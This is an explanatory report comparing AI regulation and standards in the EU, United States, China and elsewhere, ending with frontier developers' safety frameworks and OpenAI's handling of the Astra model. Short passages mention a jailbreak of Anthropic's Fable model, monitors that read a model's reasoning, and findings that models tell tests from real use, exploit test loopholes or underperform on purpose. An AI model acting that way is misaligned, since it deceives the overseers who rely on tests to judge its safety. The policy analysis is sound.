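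EN 18286 is a standard for running an organisation, so a supplier that follows it can claim the presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for the accuracy of its tool or the quality of its training data. Other articles of the Act cover those, and JTC 21 has yet to finish the corresponding standards. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse its internal audits and staff training, but it would have to add anything the Act requires that its own policy left out.

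### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the standards' structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. A committee that works by consensus was unlikely to solve these problems in two months.

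In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. If a draft did well at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote on the final text.

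There are reasonable objections to both steps. Much of a standard's content depends on who drafts it, and a small group working quickly favours experts whose employers can spare them. A trade union representative who follows several committees at once is less likely to keep up. Skipping the vote may matter more, because comments from the enquiry would then not be addressed until the next version. The Commission might have to assess a text whose flaws several countries had already pointed out.

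CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. It said it had consulted the EU-funded groups that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests, and that the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. This largely answers the complaint about access, but it does not help a company that has to apply a flawed standard while JTC 21 prepares the next version. However, the Commission can still refuse to cite a text that does not meet the law's requirements.

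CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 by formal vote in June 2026. They had published it by 30 July, the date of CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). European Parliament Research dates its publication to October, but that was when the Official Journal cited it. According to Digital Policy Alert, the citation came through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026. EN 18286 therefore gives a presumption of conformity, nearly three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

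The other standards were still in development on 21 October. In July, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed the progress of seven of them.

| Subject | Draft | Position on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Open for comment until 16 July |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Open for comment until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Open for comment until 30 July |
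| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Open for comment until 20 August |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Committee working through comments before a new vote |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission; public comment expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission; public comment expected in September |

The drafts on bias and data, which matter most to someone whom a CV-screening tool has treated unfairly, were among the furthest behind. They became public only in September and were unlikely to be finished by the end of the year. Until the Commission cites the standards, the tool's supplier has to work out from the Act itself what counts as adequate training data.

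### How the law came to wait for the standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, although harmonised standards are voluntary and the rules could in principle have applied without them. Its recitals cite the late standards and member states' delays in setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act.

The Official Journal published the regulation, dated 8 July 2026, on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Secondary sources give different dates for when legislators adopted it, including 29 May from European Parliament Research.

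| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates are fixed. The Commission had originally proposed that the rules start once standards and other support were available, and by these dates at the latest. Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the remaining standards are late again, providers will have to meet the requirements without the presumption of conformity. Under the recitals, the Commission should have support measures ready in time, but they contain no consequence if it does not.

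As a fallback, the Commission can write "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said it was not planning any, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* warns that adopting such specifications before a planned reform of the standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

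Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only gained time. This is a fair judgement of the standards, because an extra 16 months does not make it easier to agree on a test for bias. But the delay has a real effect on job applicants, who must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections against bad hiring tools.

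If a supplier has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027. Most AI products change often, so how long suppliers can use this exemption will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining a model as a significant change.

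The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further documents from the standards bodies for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product safety law. It moves machinery out of the main high-risk regime, so the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards there until machinery has its own, which is a sensible way to avoid a gap if the AI Act's standards are ready in time.

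### Private committees and questions of rights

A standard for floor polishers sets how hot a casing may get, but a standard on bias might have to set how much worse a system may treat one group of people than another. In the earlier example, the CV tool was 16 times as likely to wrongly reject applicants over 50 as younger ones. If the standard only requires the supplier to measure that gap, the supplier decides whether it is acceptable. JTC 21 could instead set a maximum in the standard, and so decide how much unequal treatment the presumption of conformity will cover.

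Critics say a private committee should not make that second decision. Michael Veale, a technology law professor, told Euronews (2024) that standards involving fundamental rights were "still being made unaccountably and behind closed doors". The Commission's checklist makes the problem harder to avoid, because if a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices, its drafters have to make some of the difficult choices themselves.

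In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took this complaint to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. The group cited two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how they are made. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group argued that the people who write harmonised standards should follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. It wanted the public to see the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committees' minutes and working documents.

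The Commission replied that it plays a central part throughout. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21, it reviews each text before citing it, and anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry. It considered industry's large role reasonable because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness.

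Outsiders cannot check much of this. The Commission has no official figures on whom the experts represent, and the membership list does not name their employers. An "independent" expert might be a retired professor or a consultant with clients in the industry. The Commission also said it must refuse requests for contributions and minutes because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Members of the public can comment on a draft, but they cannot find out who asked for a particular clause or why the committee accepted it.

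The law on this point is unsettled. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court's 2024 ruling concerned finished standards. The judges took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission holds that drafts and minutes are not law, since a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. That is correct, but the committee has already made its decisions by then.

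Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, and her office published a news item two days later titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to follow these suggestions. Her favourable view of the review process also rests on little experience with AI standards, since the Commission had cited its first AI Act standard only six weeks earlier.

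The Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on European standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists new rules on transparency and inclusiveness among the changes. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on them, and JTC 21 may finish its current drafts before they do.

The objection is strongest where a standard would decide how much harm to people's rights is acceptable, and much weaker where it specifies how to measure that harm. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging best practices. Legislators could set the limits themselves and let JTC 21 decide how to measure harm, but so far they have not set any limits for bias. Equality law still applies whatever a standard contains, so a court can find discrimination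 if a rejected applicant sues. Few will sue, however, so the committee has more influence than its formal powers suggest.

### Whether European standards could become global

Foreign companies that want to sell to the EU's 450 million people often follow its rules everywhere, because one version of a product is cheaper to maintain than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". The effect is strongest when a product or process is hard to vary by market.

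EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, has a fair chance of being used outside Europe. An American supplier that sets up such a system for its European sales will probably use it at home too, since it would be inconvenient for the same engineers to follow two sets of procedures. Product safeguards are easier to limit to one market. The supplier could add human review for European customers and switch it off for everyone else. Suppliers may therefore be more likely to extend European management procedures to other markets than European product safeguards.

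BSI has already published the standard outside the EU, in a British edition titled *BS EN 18286:2026*. This is weak evidence of influence because BSI belongs to CEN, whose members have to adopt its European standards. A British company that follows the standard gains no presumption of conformity under British law.

A regulator outside the EU, such as one in Brazil, could recommend EN 18286, but the country would need its own law to give the standard legal force, and that law might protect different things from the AI Act. World trade rules also point governments towards international standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. The EU can argue for using EN 18286 instead because ISO/IEC 42001 does not suit the aims of the AI Act, but a country with different aims would need a different argument.

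ISO and IEC could turn EN 18286 into an international standard, but national bodies from outside Europe would then have a say in its content. They would have little reason to keep the parts that follow the AI Act most closely, which are what distinguish it from ISO/IEC 42001. Copyright may also cause European and international standards to diverge further. After the 2024 judgment, lawyers argued that free access to harmonised standards would stop national bodies from selling them for substantial sums. ISO and IEC also depend on sales, so they have reason to be wary of letting the EU cite their texts.

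The EU does not yet have a standard that other countries could adopt for the most capable models. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models and instead referred their developers to a code of practice that gives no presumption of conformity.

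## National frameworks: the United States, China and others

The EU sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. The United States has no federal statute imposing such duties. Its government works mainly through voluntary frameworks and testing agreements, though in June 2026 it also used export controls to restrict two models. China has binding rules and detailed standards for complying with them.

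### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify organisations that follow it. It divides the work into four functions.

Under "govern", the company with the CV-screening tool would decide who answers for the tool and how much risk it will tolerate. Under "map", it would record what the tool is for and whom it could harm. Under "measure", it would test the tool, for example by comparing error rates for older and younger applicants. Under "manage", it would decide whether to go ahead, which problems to fix first and how to switch the tool off. The company keeps governing throughout and repeats the other three as the tool changes.

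The functions contain 72 subcategories, each describing a result, such as having evaluated a system for bias and documented the findings. NIST explicitly does not set a risk tolerance. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company can therefore document a serious bias, keep the tool if the law allows it, and still have followed the framework.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that covers 12 risks, including confident false statements and help with making weapons. States can give such documents legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a defence to a company that substantially complies with the profile and finds its own violation through an internal review.

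The framework's content also depends on who is in office. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it. An administration can order such a change without approval from Congress, and foreign regulators who have built on the framework have no say in it.

### Testing before release

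NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI industry's main contact in the federal government for testing. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them.

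The public learns little from NIST's testing of AI models. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

President Trump gave the security agencies a larger role through Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with four steps:

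1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose partners for early access, to help protect critical infrastructure.

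Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, which may happen earlier than public release, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A draft set the period at 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives objected that this would slow releases. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

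The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the scheme. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to security. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

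The administration has kept the details from the public. On 4 August officials went through a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but the officials had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Later that month the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

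Classifying the benchmark makes sense because developers could train models to do well on it and attackers could learn from it. Those reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. Axios, in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), expected it to cover matters such as confidentiality and intellectual property, which the government could publish without helping an attacker. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's testers could lose pre-release access to American models.

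### Eighteen days without Fable

The government has also used compulsion. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Fable was on general release, while fewer customers had Mythos, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

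Anthropic switched off both models for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality. Sorting would have been hard, according to the law firm, because requests often reach a model through other companies' software and automated agents, so a check at login would miss many users.

The government's letter did not give detailed reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, in which a user asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent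 process set out in statute.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government published no evidence that could be used to check Anthropic's account. The lack of a published threshold is a stronger objection. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable's safeguards before launch. Cooperating on testing therefore did not guarantee that the company could keep selling the model.

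The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models on 30 June. As conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department may reimpose the restrictions if the company falls short. In the same period, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which was hard to refuse after what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

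European customers also lost Fable, and complying with European law could not have protected them. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch".

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees it all. The Accord covers biological and chemical risks as well as cybersecurity, a wider scope than the June order's. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called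 it morally binding.

The companies agreed on dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Date | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

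The auditors are due a month before the standards, and they have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal. If each company writes its own, as it does its objectives under ISO/IEC 42001, two auditors could pass two companies that meet quite different requirements.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks of the Accord, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells accredited AI audits and certified Anthropic against ISO/IEC 42001, so it would profit from a rule requiring accreditation. She still has a point, because an accreditation body such as ANAB can check the competence of an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, while the Accord's four layers include no such check.

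### California and New York

The clearest binding duties on American frontier developers come from states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its requirements fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They also send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which matters because a company may never sell its strongest model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Center Forward (2026), a Washington policy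 group, notes that the law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let California block a release.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version applies from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office to oversee them.

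Congress may override both laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a draft Great American AI Act that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Supporters of pre-emption say that a patchwork of state rules slows American companies. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks its sweeping pre-emption would make it harmful on balance. The patchwork is still small, with two similar state laws, so the argument for replacing them depends mostly on what Congress would enact instead.

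### China: rules, standards and a framework

China regulates AI through several binding measures aimed at particular services. The most important for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A provider whose publicly available service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator reviews the service before launch. The measures do not cover models that a company develops and uses only internally.

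China's detailed requirements are set out in national standards, which are mandatory if prefixed GB and recommended if prefixed GB/T. GB/T 45654 covers the security of generative AI services. Although it is only recommended, providers have a strong reason to follow it because regulators judge filings against the same kinds of test. It builds on a 2024 document that requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including discrimination and content that undermines the state. The provider must put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model is also tested on a sample of questions it should refuse and a sample it should answer. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first and no more than 5 per cent of the second.

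Few AI documents anywhere contain pass marks like these. But most of the marks concern the content of a model's answers, and a provider can meet them without showing that its model would be useless to a skilled hacker. The second refusal test is sensible because without it a model could pass by refusing almost everything.

China's mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438, took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a regulation that requires the labels. The standard works in two layers.

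The first is a label that people can notice. A chatbot's text needs a notice at the start, the end or another suitable point. On an image, the letters must be at least 5 per cent as high as the shorter side, or 54 pixels on a 1,920 by 1,080 picture. A video needs a label of the same relative size for at least its first two seconds. An audio file needs a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

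The second layer is hidden in the file's metadata, where the provider records that AI made the content, who produced it and a reference number. Online platforms have to look for this record. They mark the content for users as AI-generated if they find the record, as possibly AI-generated if they don't find it but the uploader says AI made the content, and as suspected AI-generated if they only detect signs of AI.

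Labelling is one of the few AI duties that are easy to test, because an inspector can check most of it with simple software. But a screenshot discards the metadata, and cropping can remove the visible label. Platforms then have to rely on detection, which misses some AI-generated content and flags some that is authentic. Users can also ask a provider for content without the visible label, as long as they accept responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. A label only shows where a picture came from, so readers still have to judge whether the picture is misleading.

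China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, has no legal force, so developers can disregard it until regulators turn its contents into binding rules. The national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, maintains it to list risks and responses and to guide future standards. The framework covers risks within the technology, risks from its use and wider effects on society. It grades them by where people use a system, how capable the system is and how widely it has spread. Version 2.0 gives more attention than its predecessor to loss of human control and the misuse of open models, which are much closer to the concerns of Western frontier safety work than the content tests are.

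### South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom

South Korea put its rules into a single statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act supports the AI industry, imposes duties on "high-impact" uses such as hiring and medical care, requires notices on generative AI, and sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in Korea whom the regulator can contact. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That sum is too small to matter to a frontier developer, so the Act depends on companies wanting to keep good relations with the government.

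Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes no fines. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give guidance. This can work where companies take official guidance seriously, as large Japanese ones usually do, but a small foreign developer with no office in Tokyo has less obvious reason to follow it.

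Singapore has concentrated on testing. Its AI Verify toolkit, first released in 2022, combines software tests for properties such as fairness and robustness with a checklist of a company's processes, and produces a report that the company can show to customers. The government does not set a pass mark. In January 2026 it also published a governance framework for AI agents, advising companies to limit what an agent can access and to decide in advance when a person must approve its actions.

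The United Kingdom decided in 2023 to have existing regulators apply five principles within their own fields, so the financial regulator deals with AI in banks and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. Its more distinctive contribution is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. The institute has expertise that most regulators lack, but it relies on developers for access and cannot stop a release.

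### One model in three jurisdictions

Suppose an American company with revenue of several billion dollars trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to offer it as a chatbot in the United States, the EU and China in January 2027. In practice, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

| | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told? | No federal agency; California and New York after a serious incident | The European Commission, within two weeks | The Cyberspace Administration, before launch |
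| What is tested? | Cyber and other national security risks, if the company agrees | Systemic risks, by the company itself | Mainly the content of answers |
| What is published? | A risk framework and a report on the model, under state law | A summary of the training data | The service's filing; labels on its output |
| Who can stop it? | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The Commission | The Cyberspace Administration |

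The first duty arises in Europe, possibly before training ends. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The invented model uses 30 times the European threshold and three times California's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed only the European threshold, so its American developer would have to notify the Commission but would have no duties under California's SB 53.

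The next step is testing. In the United States the company can offer the model to CAISI and the NSA, and the results will probably be classified. In Europe it has to evaluate the model for systemic risks itself, including by trying to break the model's safeguards, and be ready to show its documentation to the Commission's AI Office. In China it has to test the model on the question banks and wait for the regulator to accept its filing, with no guaranteed date.

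None of these results can replace another. A score on the American benchmark would not show how the model answers questions about Chinese politics, and European officials could not rely on it if they were not allowed to see it. The company therefore tests the same model three times, yet officials in a fourth country who want to know whether the model is dangerous may learn little from any of the tests.

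After launch, the company would face several deadlines for reporting incidents. If it established on a Monday that the model had caused a critical safety incident, with no immediate danger to life, New York would require a report by Thursday and California within 15 days. The AI Act requires a report to the AI Office without undue delay, but it has its own definition of a "serious incident", so the company's lawyers would first have to determine whether the incident met it.

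The powers to stop the model also differ in how predictable they are. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It must follow the Act's procedure, and the company can go to court. The Chinese regulator can withhold acceptance of the filing, order a service to suspend, or have a foreign service blocked. The American government has officially ruled out licensing under the June order, but it took only an afternoon to cut off a leading American model worldwide, and it is the only one of the three known to have done so.

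### What a crosswalk can do

Because there are so many documents, companies use crosswalks, which are tables that match the items of one framework with those of another. NIST's website has one between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Singapore and NIST published another between AI Verify and the NIST framework in October 2023, and Singapore has also matched AI Verify with ISO/IEC 42001. Crosswalks save work because a company that has already written an impact assessment for one document can see where it might reuse it for another.

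Subcategory Map 5.1 of the NIST framework, for example, matches clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001. Under Map 5.1, an organisation identifies and documents how likely and how large each impact of a system is, good or bad, drawing on sources such as past uses, incident reports and outside feedback. Clause 6.1.4 requires the impact assessment that feeds into a company's risk assessment.

The two matched items both concern effects on people and call for a written record. The company with the CV tool could use the same document for both, describing its 500 wrong rejections.

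The table does not show how the two items differ. A company can ignore Map 5.1 without breaking any rule, but if it ignores clause 6.1.4 it can fail its audit and lose its certificate. The NIST item refers to likelihood, magnitude and benefits, while the ISO clause refers to foreseeable misuse and to society as a whole, so an assessment that satisfied one could leave a gap under the other. The table also does not show whether anyone outside the company has read the assessment, and neither item sets a limit on wrong rejections.

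Errors can also build up when people chain crosswalks. If an item in AI Verify partly matches one in the NIST framework, and that one partly matches a clause of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Verify item and the ISO/IEC clause may have very little in common. A regulator who relied on such a chain to accept an AI Verify report in place of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would be assuming an overlap that nobody had checked.

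## The most capable models: safety frameworks, thresholds and tests

Frontier models fit existing standards badly because their worst dangers are rare and severe, so nobody has a failure rate to compare with a limit. The developer also holds most of the evidence, and an auditor sees only what the developer shares. The developer knows what the training data contained, can test the model without safeguards, and sees how its own staff use the model before customers have access to it.

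Even full access might not be enough for reliable testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently after release.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework leave it to each organisation to set its own risk limits. Frontier developers have set some limits in documents called safety frameworks. These name the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, the level at which each becomes a serious concern, and what the developer will do if a model reaches that level.

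### How a framework works: the case of Astra

OpenAI applied its framework to a model called Astra in August and September 2026 and announced most of the steps as it took them.

The first step in a safety framework is to name the capabilities it covers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A tracked capability must create a risk of severe harm, and that risk must be measurable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Requiring measurability keeps the framework practical but leaves out dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. For example, deliberate underperformance in safety tests is only a "research category", with no threshold.

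Each tracked capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had similarly applied the High safeguards for biology to an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Acting on doubt is sensible when a missed danger could kill thousands of people, but the company itself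 decides how much doubt justifies the safeguards.

The framework listed no safeguards for Critical models. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the Astra activities that did not meet its new security requirements. It isolated the model's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and set up monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can interrupt risky actions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing power and that OpenAI was revising the framework at the same time.

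The last step is the release decision. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, the first to reach that level. Two days later, the company released it as GPT-6 Astra with the stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI limited access to the strongest cyber tools and accepted that this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

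The release came 27 days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out the Critical level. The framework did lead the company to look for the danger, disclose it, pay for monitoring and hold back some features. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, decided which safeguards were still needed while it had a valuable product to release, and judged those safeguards sufficient. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing, but the framework gives none of them a veto.

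### One danger, three thresholds

All three leading American developers have a threshold for models that help people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) define it differently than OpenAI does.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
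| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
| What the help leads to | Making or obtaining a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and deploying it | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Creating a known threat |
| Baseline | Not stated at this level | A world without generative AI | Tools available in 2021 |
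| Main response | Filters, access controls, continual attempts to break the safeguards, security controls | Stronger security for the model, and a reasoned case that the remaining risk is acceptable | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security |

Suppose a model could guide a chemistry graduate through making a known poison but couldn't help spread it. It would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, which requires only that the novice can create the threat. Anthropic's threshold also covers deploying the weapon, so Anthropic could argue that the model doesn't cross it. Google would have to estimate whether the poison added to expected harm on a severe scale, which depends on how often such people succeed in using what they make. The three companies could therefore honestly reach different conclusions from the same test results.

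The wording also leaves open how many people the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If a million people had the required background, the first reading would mean 100 potential attackers and the second a million.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a higher threshold for new kinds of weapons. Anthropic's applies when a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. OpenAI's applies when a model could enable an expert to develop an agent comparable to the most dangerous biological agents, or could complete the whole production process without human intervention. In April 2026, Google added a lower level for attacks that would do "significant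 but not severe harm". Models at that level go through a lighter version of the same process.

The frameworks don't all cover the same dangers. Google and OpenAI have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate one. Only Google has a threshold for manipulating people on a large scale, and it describes that threshold as exploratory.

These limits also change often. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth took effect in July. The May revision changed the threshold for new weapons. Developers learn quickly about these risks, so a limit that stayed fixed for five years, as an ISO standard can, would probably be worse. But anyone tracking whether models are getting closer to a limit also has to check whether the limit has changed.

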